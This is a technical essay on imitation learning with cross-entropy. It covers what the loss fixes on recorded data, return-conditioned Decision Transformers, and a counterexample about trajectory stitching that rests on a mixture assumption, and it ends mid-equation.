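# Cross-entropy imitation: what it fixes on the training data and what must be assumed to predict sequence models on unseen trajectories

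## Sequence models that act by predicting the next action

A sequence model takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to each item that could come next. In language models, the most familiar kind, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same kind of model can play a video game or move a robot arm if engineers train it on records of earlier behaviour and have the game or robot carry out the actions it predicts. This training is a form of imitation, and its success is usually measured by cross-entropy, a score based on how much probability the model gave to what the record contains.

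### States, actions, rewards and policies

When a commuter drives home from the office, the state is the situation at a given moment, including where the car is, how late it is and whether it is raining. An action is a choice open to the driver, such as taking the highway or the ring road. A reward is a number attached to each step, here minus the minutes the step took, so a quicker drive has a higher total. A trajectory is the record of one whole drive, with its states, actions and rewards in order. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, such as taking the highway nine times in ten when it is dry and the ring road otherwise.

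Reinforcement learning is the search for policies with a high expected total reward. In the general setup described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. The agent usually learns from its own attempts, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try actions itself. The policies that produced those trajectories may have been good, bad or a mixture.

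A model that predicts the next action becomes a policy when a program uses its predictions to choose actions. The model receives a context, which is all the information available to it before the prediction. In a driving task, this might be only the current junction or the whole drive so far. The model then assigns a probability to each action. The program samples one action, executes it, adds the outcome to the context and runs the model again. This process is called a rollout, and during it the model predicts partly from its own past actions.

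### Softmax, cross-entropy and behaviour cloning

Inside the model, each possible action $a$ in context $c$ first receives a score $z_a$, which can be any finite number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If the scores are 2 for the highway, 0 for the ring road and −5 for a farm track, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0008. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every action has a probability above zero, however low its score. This is true in every context, even before training, and training on the data changes only how large each probability is.

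Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the action in the record. Over $N$ recorded steps:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid c_i)$$

With the scores above, a recorded turn onto the highway adds 0.13 to the sum, the ring road 2.13 and the farm track 7.13. The penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives to a recorded action approaches zero. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if a class of models allows probabilities of zero, the loss can become infinite and the model that training selects can be arbitrarily bad. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the record.

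Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions. It treats the policy as a classifier, with states as inputs and actions as labels. The demonstrator need not perform well. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the expert policy to be arbitrary and judge the learned policy by how much less total reward it earns than the expert.

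Behaviour cloning differs from ordinary classification because the training loss averages over situations that the demonstrator reached, while the trained policy meets situations that its own actions bring about. Murphy points out that a policy can have a low error on the first set and a large error on the second. For example, a policy trained to imitate a driver may miss an exit, end up on a road absent from the training data, perform worse there, and so drift further.

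### Asking for a return

Plain cloning has another weakness when the records are of mixed quality, since it copies the slow drives along with the quick ones. Return conditioning is a way round this. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

In a finished record, anyone can compute the future return at each step from the rewards that follow. During training, the model receives this return along with the state and learns which action the demonstrator took when that return followed. At run time, nobody knows the future return, so the operator supplies a desired one.

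*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the method. Training minimises the negative log probability of each recorded action given the state and the return. At run time, a conditioning function $f$ sets the target return for each state, and the policy is $\pi(a \mid s, f(s))$. Training does not restrict $f$ to returns that appear in the data.

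The best-known system of this kind, and the central case here, is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It uses a transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern language models. Each trajectory becomes a flat sequence that repeats return-to-go, state and action, in that order, for every time step. The network receives the last $K$ time steps, or $3K$ tokens; $K$ was 30 for most of the Atari games tested. A separate learned layer for each of the three kinds of item converts it into a vector of a common size, and another vector marks the time step. A causal mask hides later items from earlier positions. At each state's position, the network predicts the action that came next. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but found no improvement.

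These models are trained with cross-entropy when actions are discrete, such as joystick moves. When actions are continuous, such as joint torques, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded action, so the model outputs a single action rather than a probability distribution over actions. Results on continuous control therefore bear only indirectly on arguments about cross-entropy.

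At run time, the operator chooses a target return and gives it to the model along with the starting state. The model predicts an action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. The program then adds the action, the new state and the reduced target to the context, dropping the oldest items once there are more than $K$ steps. This loop repeats until the episode ends.

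The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* follows a Friday commute that takes 43 minutes because of rain and a slow truck. Suppose an operator had asked a Decision Transformer for a return of −30, meaning a half-hour drive, and its choices had led to this 43-minute commute.

| Situation | Minutes until the next row | Return-to-go in the finished record | Target during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
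| Leaving the office | 5 | −43 | −30 |
| At the car, in the rain | 15 | −38 | −25 |
| Leaving the highway | 10 | −23 | −10 |
| Secondary road, behind a truck | 10 | −13 | 0 |
| Home street | 3 | −3 | +10 |
| Home | | 0 | +13 |

Behind the truck, the model has to predict an action for a driver with zero minutes left until home. On the home street, it has to predict one for a driver with minus ten minutes left. No logbook of real drives contains either combination of location and remaining time, though the secondary road and the home street may appear in it every day.

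An operator can cause this from the first step by setting the initial target return too high. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people generally set it above the highest return the task theoretically allows, to push the model towards better trajectories. Subtracting the rewards received from such a target never closes the gap, because each later target still exceeds whatever the rest of the episode could yield. Every context in the run therefore pairs a state with a return that could not have followed it.

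Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that, in theory, only the latest return-to-go affects the prediction, so feeding in the whole series is redundant. Their experiments indicate that this redundancy can hurt performance. Their version passes only observations and actions through the transformer and uses the latest return-to-go to guide the action. The user must still choose a target return.

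The Decision Transformer performed well on standard tests. On a scale where 100 matches an expert, Chen and colleagues report average scores across nine simulated locomotion datasets of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (then a leading method), and 47.7 for behaviour cloning without returns. The Decision Transformer's results on Atari were more mixed. It beat Conservative Q-Learning on Breakout by 267.5 to 211.1 but lost on Qbert by 15.4 to 104.2.

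### The rival method: dynamic programming

Conservative Q-Learning belongs to an older family of methods based on dynamic programming, which works with value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) characterises Decision Transformer training partly by what it lacks, above all a value function. A value is an estimate of the reward still to come from a state, and dynamic programming passes these estimates backwards from step to step. Temporal-difference learning does this from experience. In the Friday drive, the commuter leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes; ten minutes later, behind the truck, the estimate is another ten. The method immediately treats 20 minutes as the better figure for the highway exit and, with a step size of one half, moves the old estimate from 15 to 17.5. A method that waits for the actual outcome, 23 minutes, would move it to 19,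 but only after the driver is home. Because estimates attach to states, what the method learns about a junction from one drive also improves the estimates for other drives that pass through it, which lets the method combine, or stitch, parts of different trajectories. However, the method can be unstable. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, explain that, with neural networks, the usual guarantees require a network class that can represent the result of every such update, and that enlarging the network does not ensure this.

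### Text as a sequence of actions

Language modelling fits the same scheme with no change to the loss. Rohatgi and colleagues spell out the correspondence. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment does nothing but append the token to the text. A policy over tokens then defines a probability for a whole continuation of a prompt $x$, by multiplication. With three tokens $u$, $v$ and $w$ the product has three factors, and each further token adds one more:

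$$P(uvw \mid x) = \pi(u \mid x)\cdot \pi(v \mid xu)\cdot \pi(w \mid xuv)$$

Training a language model to maximise the log of this product over a body of text is behaviour cloning with log loss, where the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Results about one setting can therefore apply to the other if their conditions hold in both.

The two settings differ in whether a rollout can return to states in the training data. A driver who takes a wrong turn can return to a junction that the logbook covers. In text, the state contains the entire history, so two passages with different beginnings never reach the same state, and once a continuation matches none of the recorded texts, no longer version of it will match one either. A Decision Transformer falls in between, because unfamiliar states and actions drop out of its context after $K$ steps, but a shortfall in reward stays in the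 target until the end of the run, as the +10 on the home street does.

### Two ways for a context to be unseen

A context can be missing from the data by chance. The logbook has no drive from a rainy Tuesday in March when the driver left at 6:10, though such drives happen and a longer logbook would include one. The standard machine learning test for this case is to hold back some data from the same source and measure the loss on it. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) stresses that *test loss* in this sense concerns new samples from the distribution that produced the training data.

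A data source may also never produce a context at all. Its support is the set of contexts and sequences it produces with positive probability, and collecting more data from it does not help outside that set. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a toy language in which every sentence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No sentence can begin with "abaa". A trained model will still complete that prompt, because softmax gives probabilities for any input, but the completion does not affect the training or test loss, even with unlimited data. Reizinger and colleagues trained one transformer normally and two more with an extra training signal about such prompts, which was helpful in one case and harmful in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss but completed the impossible prompts very differently.

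A context can be missing from the training data even when each of its parts is common there. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that receive a goal state instead of a target return. In its five-state example, two policies collect the data. A path leads from state 2 through state 3 to state 4, but neither policy ever travels from 2 to 4, so the pair "now in 2, heading for 4" never occurs in training, even with infinite data. Dynamic programming can pass value back from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Supervised training has no guarantee for the missing pair, because its guarantees apply to new samples from the training distribution.

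In practice, a model's predictions can be as poorly determined in a context with a tiny but positive probability as in an impossible one. Reizinger and colleagues also prove, for one family of artificial text sources, that a model can match the source almost perfectly on average and still lack a specific ability that the source has, because the prompts that require it are so rare that failing on them barely raises the loss.

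Cross-entropy constrains a sequence model's behaviour in the recorded contexts, but predicting its behaviour outside the support is harder and requires a further assumption. In a theorem about Decision Transformers, Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-entropy forces the model to keep some probability on imitating each trajectory in the dataset. To predict what the model does when an operator requests a return that no trajectory achieved, they also assume that it mixes the policies it learned for the recorded trajectories. The loss supports the first claim, but the mixing assumption needs separate justification.

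## What cross-entropy settles on the recorded data

Simple counting is enough to show that cross-entropy keeps some probability on every recorded action. It also gives each exact probability if the model can set its probabilities in each context independently.

### The best prediction is a share of the record

Let $n(c)$ be the number of recorded steps with context $c$, and $n(c,a)$ the number of those steps at which the demonstrator took action $a$. Collecting equal terms turns the loss over $N$ recorded steps into a sum over distinct contexts:

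$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_a n(c,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid c)$$

An unrestricted model can change its probabilities in one context and leave all the others alone, so each context is a separate problem. Write $p_a = n(c,a)/n(c)$ for the share of action $a$ in context $c$, and $\pi_a$ for the model's probability. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p_a \log \pi_a \;=\; -\sum_a p_a \log p_a \;+\; \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{\pi_a}$$

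The first part is the entropy of the recorded actions, which no model can change. The second is the KL divergence from the shares to the model's probabilities. Since $\log x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$,

$$-\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{\pi_a} \;\le\; \sum_{a:\,p_a>0} p_a\left(\frac{\pi_a}{p_a}-1\right) \;=\; \sum_{a:\,p_a>0}\pi_a - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi_a = p_a$ for every action. The minimiser is

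$$\pi^*(a\mid c) = \frac{n(c,a)}{n(c)}$$

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the loss of a language model in the same way. Statisticians call the ratio the relative frequency, and using it to estimate probabilities is the oldest way to build a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 927 uses of "want" in a set of restaurant queries, 608 of them followed by "to". A model that uses only the previous word therefore gives "to" a probability of 608/927, or about 0.66, after "want".

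Assigning probability zero to any recorded action makes the loss infinite, because that action's term is infinite and no other term is negative. A context that never occurs has $n(c)=0$, so its ratio is zero divided by zero. It contributes nothing to the sum, so the loss is the same whatever probabilities the model assigns there.

Suppose the record contains one junction, where drivers turned left three times and right once. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.562 in natural logs, when the model assigns probability 3/4 to left and 1/4 to right. Uniform guessing has a loss of 0.693. A model that assigns only 0.001 to right has a loss of about 1.73, much worse than guessing, even though it gives 0.999 to the more common action.

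With return conditioning, the context includes the return that followed, so the shares are taken among drives with the same return. If the three left turns led to drives of 30, 40 and 40 minutes and the right turn to one of 30, then for a return of −30 the record has one L and one R, and the optimum is 1/2 each. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the general formula for unlimited data. With $\beta$ for the policy that produced the data and $g$ for the return,

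$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

For L at −30 this is $3/4 \times (1/3)/(1/2) = 1/2$, which matches the count. The denominator is zero for any return that the data source never produces from that state.

### Squared error averages the actions

If we code the same actions as numbers, L as −1 and R as +1, and train a model to minimise squared distance, the best single prediction is the mean, $(-1-1-1+1)/4 = -0.5$, an action nobody took. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that can reach one point with its joints in several positions. The average of those joint positions may not reach the point.

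*Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) notes that the log loss of a Gaussian with fixed variance reduces to mean squared error. Squared error is therefore the log loss of a very restricted model, a single bump of fixed width in which only the centre can vary. Cross-entropy over separate labels has the opposite weakness because it ignores the geometry of the outcomes, according to *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026). If a steering angle is divided into a hundred bins, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on the bin next to the recorded one or on the bin for full lock in the opposite direction.

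The averaging error matters less in common robot benchmarks than the example suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression policies with generative ones, which output a distribution over actions, on 28 behaviour-cloning benchmarks. With matched architectures, the generative policies did better by more than 5% on only a few tasks, most of which need high precision. When the team replaced a generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, success fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. Datres and colleagues likewise found few observations with several distinct answers in standard simulated benchmarks.

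Averaging may do more harm when the data deliberately mix different behaviours. In a pick-and-place task where each record covers only half of the job, Zhou and colleagues used a policy with several peaks to generate new trajectories. When they replaced it with a single-peaked policy, success fell to zero, probably because the averaged policy could not produce the combinations the task required.

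### From single actions to whole trajectories

The shares multiply. Take a text with prompt $x$ and continuation $uvw$, and let $n(xu)$ count the records that begin with $x$ followed by $u$. If the context is the full history, each count appears once above a line and once below:

$$\frac{n(xu)}{n(x)}\cdot\frac{n(xuv)}{n(xu)}\cdot\frac{n(xuvw)}{n(xuv)} = \frac{n(xuvw)}{n(x)}$$

The product is the frequency of the whole continuation in the data. A driving record also contains the environment's responses, and unless these are deterministic, the product must include their recorded shares as factors. The loss, similarly, adds across steps. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses an exact chain rule in which the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences equals the sum of the divergences at each step, each averaged over histories from the data source.

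The cancellation fails if the model's only input is the current state. Suppose drivers reach the same second junction whichever way they turn at the first, and the record contains three drives with two left turns and one with two right turns. At each junction, 3/4 of the recorded turns are left.

| Drive | Share of the record | Full history as context | Current junction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
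| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Right, right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The model with the shorter context assigns 6/16 of its probability to drives nobody made. It still assigns some probability to every recorded drive, but the rarer one's probability drops from 1/4 to 1/16.

Jurafsky and Martin show the same effect in text generated from counts of Shakespeare's words. A model that conditions on one previous word produces sentences Shakespeare never wrote, which make little sense beyond neighbouring words. A model that conditions on three previous words produces "It cannot be but so", which is copied from *King John*, because "It cannot be" has only seven continuations in the record. Zhou and colleagues use this recombination to generate new trajectories. They train a policy that conditions only on the current state, run it inside a learned simulation of the environment,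 and keep the new trajectories whose predicted return is higher than any return in the dataset.

A Decision Transformer's context is a window of $K$ steps. The count-based optimum can switch from one recorded trajectory to another only where the two match on everything in that window, including the returns-to-go. With continuous states and a window of 30 steps, exact matches will be rare, so most contexts in the data will have a single recorded action with a share of one.

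### A floor under every recorded trajectory

A model need not reach the optimum for its loss to guarantee something about each trajectory. Let $N$ now count trajectories, let $P(\tau_i)$ be the product of the model's action probabilities along trajectory $i$, and let $\bar{L}$ be the mean trajectory loss, the average of $-\log P(\tau_i)$. With discrete actions, every term in that average is zero or more, so no single term can exceed the total:

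$$-\log P(\tau_i) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P(\tau_j) = N\bar{L} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad P(\tau_i) \ge e^{-N\bar{L}}$$

For continuous actions the argument breaks down, since a probability density can exceed one and make its term negative.

In the one-junction example, the floor is $e^{-4\times 0.562}$, about 0.105, while the model gives R a probability of 0.25. For 400 drives with the same loss, the floor falls to about $10^{-98}$. The bound is weak for large $N$ because it allows for one trajectory accounting for the entire loss while the model predicts all the others perfectly. A trajectory that occurs $k$ times contributes $k$ equal terms, so its floor rises to $e^{-N\bar{L}/k}$. If 100 of the 400 drives turned right, the floor for R is again about 0.105.

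The excess of the loss over its lowest possible value is more informative than the total loss. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators to produce varied outputs, uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the excess is $\delta$, no item's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Uniform guessing at the junction has an excess of 0.131, so the error can be at most 0.256, and it is actually 0.25. For a trajectory that makes up $1/N$ of the data, Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule out a model probability of zero unless $\delta$ is below $2/N^2$. A direct calculation with the KL divergence gives a better bound for the full-history case, $P(\tau) \ge \frac{1}{N}e^{-1-N\delta}$. With 1,000 trajectories, this lower bound is about 1 in 7,400 for an excess of 0.001 and around $10^{-47}$ for an excess of 0.1.

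### Positive probability is not the achievement

Softmax alone produces the non-zero probability that Zhou and colleagues stress, even before training. Training then pushes the probability of unrecorded actions towards zero in the recorded contexts, while recorded actions keep a share that does not vanish. In Zhou and colleagues' two-step counterexample, two actions occur once each in the same first context, so the optimum gives each a probability of one half.

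This difference comes from the gradient. The derivative of a context's loss with respect to the score $z_a$ is $\pi_a - p_a$, so gradient descent lowers the score of any action whose probability exceeds its share. Suppose the driver at the junction could also make a U-turn, which nobody in the record did, and the model starts with probability 1/3 on each action. Its score for L rises, and its scores for R and the U-turn fall. For the recorded actions, the gradient reaches zero once probability equals share. The U-turn's share is zero, so its score keeps falling at a rate proportional to its remaining probability. If each action has its own free score, that probability shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes the related point that cross-entropy suppresses unrecorded tokens only implicitly, because the probabilities must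 sum to one.

Thrampoulidis states that if some token never follows some recorded context, no finite set of weights can bring the loss down to the entropy of the data, because softmax would have to give that token a probability of exactly zero. Training can only approach the entropy as the weights grow without limit.

### Models that cannot match every share

Real networks share their weights across contexts. In the extreme case, a model must make the same prediction in two different contexts. Suppose the data record three left turns in dry weather and one right turn in wet weather. A model trained on these data without access to the weather gives left a probability of 3/4 and right 1/4 in both conditions. Both recorded actions keep some probability, but right gets only 1/4 in the wet, where it is the only recorded action. More generally, the goal of training is to find the member of the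 model class with the smallest KL divergence from the data. Xu and colleagues define the target this way when the class does not contain the true source.

Such a compromise will tend to fit rare contexts poorly. If a context makes up one step in a million, lowering the probability of its recorded action to one in a million adds only 0.000014 to the average loss. A probability of exactly zero would still make the loss infinite, but a small improvement on common contexts can reduce the average loss more than a decent prediction on a rare one.

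Restricting the model class can also reduce the amount of data needed. A table of counts needs separate data for every context, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) shows that a class can avoid this exponential growth in data if its scores stay in a fixed range and change gradually with the context. The fixed range also keeps every action's probability above zero. If scores must lie between −5 and 5, each of three actions has a probability of at least 0.00002 in every context, recorded or not.

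Regularisation, meaning any pressure towards a simpler model or smaller weights, typically moves probability from recorded to unrecorded actions. The oldest version adds one to every count. At the junction with a possible U-turn, this changes the shares from 3/4, 1/4 and 0 to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The change can be much larger with a large vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the estimated probability of "to" after "want" falls from 0.66 to 0.26. Stopping training early has a similar effect if training starts from equal probabilities, because the probabilities of unrecorded actions have had less time to shrink.

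Some regularisers work in the other direction and remove recorded behaviour. Datres and colleagues analyse policies that draw a hidden code and turn it into an action. During training, an encoder derives the code from the recorded action, and a penalty with scalar weight $\beta$ pulls the encoder towards a fixed or learned prior. At run time the action is unknown, so the code is drawn from that prior. They prove that the information the code carries about the action is at most a constant divided by $\beta$. Reproducing two equally common actions exactly requires $\log 2$, or about 0.69, nats of this information, so a strong enough penalty makes exact reproduction impossible.

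### Dropping what the data contain

Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence from the demonstrator to the learner, or forward KL, over states that the demonstrator visited, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) sets out. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

$$\sum_a \pi_a \log\frac{\pi_a}{p_a}$$

At the junction, the two compare as follows.

| Model's probability for R | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
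|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.165 | 0.281 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.288 |

Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum for an unrestricted model, but the penalty for leaving out R is infinite under forward KL and modest under reverse KL. *TMPO* describes a collapse onto one option under reverse KL as free of penalty, but only the dropped option's own term is zero. Moving its probability to L still gives a penalty of 0.288. Reverse KL is also infinite if the model gives any probability to an action that never appears in the data, so practical methods minimise estimates of it.

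The choice of divergence matters most for a restricted model. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers demonstrations that do a task in several distinct ways. Minimising forward KL can make a restricted policy spread across all of them, including the useless region in between, while reverse KL lets it cover only some of them. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* hypothesises that the second behaviour is better for imitation when demonstrations are few. A robot that has to go round an obstacle, for example, may well need only one reliable route.

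An operator can also drop recorded actions after training. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides all the scores before the softmax. At the junction, the odds of L to R are 3 to 1 at $T=1$, 9 to 1 at $T=0.5$ and about 59,000 to 1 at $T=0.1$. A high temperature brings the odds closer to even and makes unrecorded actions more likely. Always taking the most probable action removes R altogether, so every run in the two-junction example goes left twice. The guarantees from cross-entropy therefore apply to a policy that samples from the model's probabilities, not to one that always takes the most probable action. If two actions have equal shares, small random differences in training determine which one the latter policy takes.

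### The solution that gradient descent approaches

The loss does not constrain the probabilities in contexts without data, yet a trained network outputs particular ones. Research on implicit bias studies which of the many solutions with minimal loss an optimiser approaches. Thrampoulidis answers this for a simplified language model in which each context has a fixed vector $h$, the scores are $Wh$, and training adjusts only the matrix $W$. The result requires that some $W$ can reproduce the recorded shares and can also separate recorded from unrecorded tokens in every context. This requirement is met when the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts.

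Under those conditions, gradient descent makes one component of $W$ converge to a finite value, at which the difference between the scores of two recorded tokens equals the log of the ratio of their shares. For L and R that is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The other component grows without limit, in the direction that gives the largest gap between recorded and unrecorded tokens for a given size. Minimising the loss under a cap on the size of $W$, then gradually raising the cap, leads to the same direction. An older result covers the case where every context has only one recorded label. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) restates it for two classes, with weights that grow in proportion to the log of training time.

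Because the scores are linear in $h$, the same $W$ also fixes the prediction for a new context. Suppose that, at some junction, drivers with a return-to-go of −40 went left half the time and straight on half the time, while those with −20 went right half the time and straight on half the time. An operator asks for −30, which was never recorded there, and the vector for this context lies halfway between the other two. Its scores are then the averages of theirs, so the probability of each action is the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two recorded contexts, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If training has reduced the probability of each unrecorded action to 0.0001, the results are about 0.97 for straight on and 0.014 each for left and right. With further training, the probability of straight on approaches one.

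Both recorded policies go straight half the time, so every weighted mixture of them does too. In this simple model, gradient descent on cross-entropy produces a policy that no such mixture can reproduce. In the new context, the probabilities of two of the three recorded actions fall toward zero, although each action keeps its full share of the probability in the old contexts.

A transformer also learns its context vectors, so −30 need not land halfway. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies how those vectors move during training. It starts from the observation that most long contexts in text are unique, so each has a single recorded continuation. In the simplest of its three artificial languages, 800 inputs describe coloured shapes, and the model must output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels do not indicate that red circles and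 red squares have anything in common. After 30 passes through the data, the vectors nevertheless clustered by shared colour and shape. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards an arrangement that depends only on the label, with all labels equally far apart. Both phases were more pronounced in larger models.

Early stopping can therefore change both how much probability the model leaves on unrecorded actions and which recorded contexts a new context resembles, and so which actions the model predicts there. But Zhao and colleagues did not test how the two phases affect predictions on new inputs. Their models also saw the same examples thousands of times, while language models usually see fresh text. Their setting is closer to that of a policy trained for many passes over a small, fixed set of trajectories.

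## A counterexample that depends on an assumption about unseen trajectories

The training loss does not cover returns absent from the data, so a theorem about what a model does when asked for such a return needs a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues prove such a theorem (Theorem 3) to show that a Decision Transformer cannot stitch trajectories. The theorem allows any context length and assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the data include every action in every state.

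### Two trajectories that each return 1

The problem has three states, two actions and two steps. Every run goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$, whichever actions the agent takes. In both $s_1$ and $s_2$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 0 and action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1. The best policy takes $a_2$ twice, for a total reward of 2.

The dataset contains two trajectories, which differ in when the reward arrives.

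| Trajectory | Return-to-go at $s_1$ | Action at $s_1$ | Return-to-go at $s_2$ | Action at $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reward | 1 | $a_1$ | 1 | $a_2$ |
| Early reward | 1 | $a_2$ | 0 | $a_1$ |

Dynamic programming solves the problem from these records. The best action at $s_2$ is worth 1, so at $s_1$, action $a_2$ is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and $a_1$ is worth 0 + 1 = 1.

A Decision Transformer that sees the full history has a loss with four terms, one for each recorded action:

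$$\ell(\pi) = -\log \pi(a_1\mid s_1,1) - \log \pi(a_2\mid s_1,1,a_1;\,s_2,1) - \log \pi(a_2\mid s_1,1) - \log \pi(a_1\mid s_1,1,a_2;\,s_2,0)$$

The two terms for $s_1$ share a context, so their sum reaches its minimum of $2\log 2$, about 1.386, when each action has probability 1/2. Each term for $s_2$ has its own context with a single recorded action, so it approaches zero as that action's probability approaches one. Given a requested return of 1, the trained model picks each action at $s_1$ with equal probability, completes the trajectory it has started, and earns 1.

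An operator who knows that 2 is possible will request 2. The model's first context is then $(s_1, 2)$, which appears nowhere in the loss.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues met the same difficulty in an earlier example. All their recorded runs from the starting state $s_0$ return 0, but some runs that begin elsewhere earn a reward of 1 from a state the agent can reach from $s_0$. Their formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy divides by the probability of the requested return, so they describe the policy at $s_0$ as undefined for a request of 1. If the operator requests 0 instead, the policy takes the right first action half the time. To collect the reward, the operator would then have to raise the request to 1 at the next state, although the usual practice is only to subtract rewards received. They acknowledge that a neural network might extrapolate to the unrecorded request, but they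 did not observe this in their controlled experiments.

### The mixture assumption

Zhou and colleagues replace the undefined policy with a rule. They assume that a policy trained on dataset $\mathcal D$ has a mapping $f_{\mathcal D}$ from the trajectory so far, $\tau$, to a weighted list of recorded trajectories:

$$f_{\mathcal D}(\tau)=\begin{cases}\{(\tau,1)\} & \text{if } \tau\in\mathcal D\\[2pt] \{(\tau_1,w_1),(\tau_2,w_2),\dots\} & \text{if } \tau\notin\mathcal D\end{cases}$$

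Any part of a recorded trajectory counts as a member of $\mathcal D$. In the unseen case, every $\tau_i$ must belong to $\mathcal D$ and end in the same state as $\tau$, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

A run starts with $\tau$ containing the step number, the starting state and the requested return $g_1$. At each step, the policy takes action $a$ with probability

$$w_1\,\pi(a\mid\tau_1)+w_2\,\pi(a\mid\tau_2)+\cdots$$

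where the trajectories and weights are the ones that $f_{\mathcal D}$ assigns to $\tau$. The algorithm then subtracts the reward from the target, as in any Decision Transformer run, and adds the action, the new state and the new target to $\tau$.

The assumption does not fix the weights, but at $(s_1,2)$ there is no choice to make. The only recorded context that ends in $s_1$ is $(s_1,1)$, so it receives all the weight, and

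$$\pi(a_2\mid s_1,2)=\pi(a_2\mid s_1,1)=\tfrac12$$

At $s_2$ the history includes the request for 2, so it is unseen whichever action the model took at $s_1$. Let $u$ be the weight on the late-reward trajectory if the model took $a_1$, and $v$ the weight on it if the model took $a_2$. Only the late-reward trajectory has $a_2$ at $s_2$, so the expected return is

$$J=\tfrac12+\tfrac12u+\tfrac12v\;\le\;\tfrac32$$

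The expected return is 1.5 if $u$ and $v$ are both 1, 1 if both are 1/2, and 0.5 if both are 0. The probability of earning the requested return of 2 is $v/2$, which is at most 1/2.

Zhou and colleagues state only that $J<2$, but their proof also gives a gap of at least 1/2 between the return and 2. The bound is 1/2 because the dataset contains equal numbers of the two trajectories. In general, the mixture assumption limits the return to $1+\pi(a_2\mid s_1,1)$. With nine early-reward trajectories for every late-reward one, the share of $a_2$ at $s_1$ would be 9/10 and the highest possible return would be 1.9.

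The strict inequality by itself doesn't depend on the assumption or on this dataset. Softmax always gives $a_1$ positive probability, so any policy that samples from a softmax earns less than 2 on average, even if it was trained on a thousand copies of the best path. This shortfall can be arbitrarily small and is unrelated to stitching, so the interesting part of the theorem is the constant gap.

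### One training loss, any answer

A small model shows that the loss does not imply the gap. Suppose the model sees only the current state and the requested return, and gives $a_2$ the probability

$$\pi(a_2\mid s,g)=\sigma(b_s+k_s g),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

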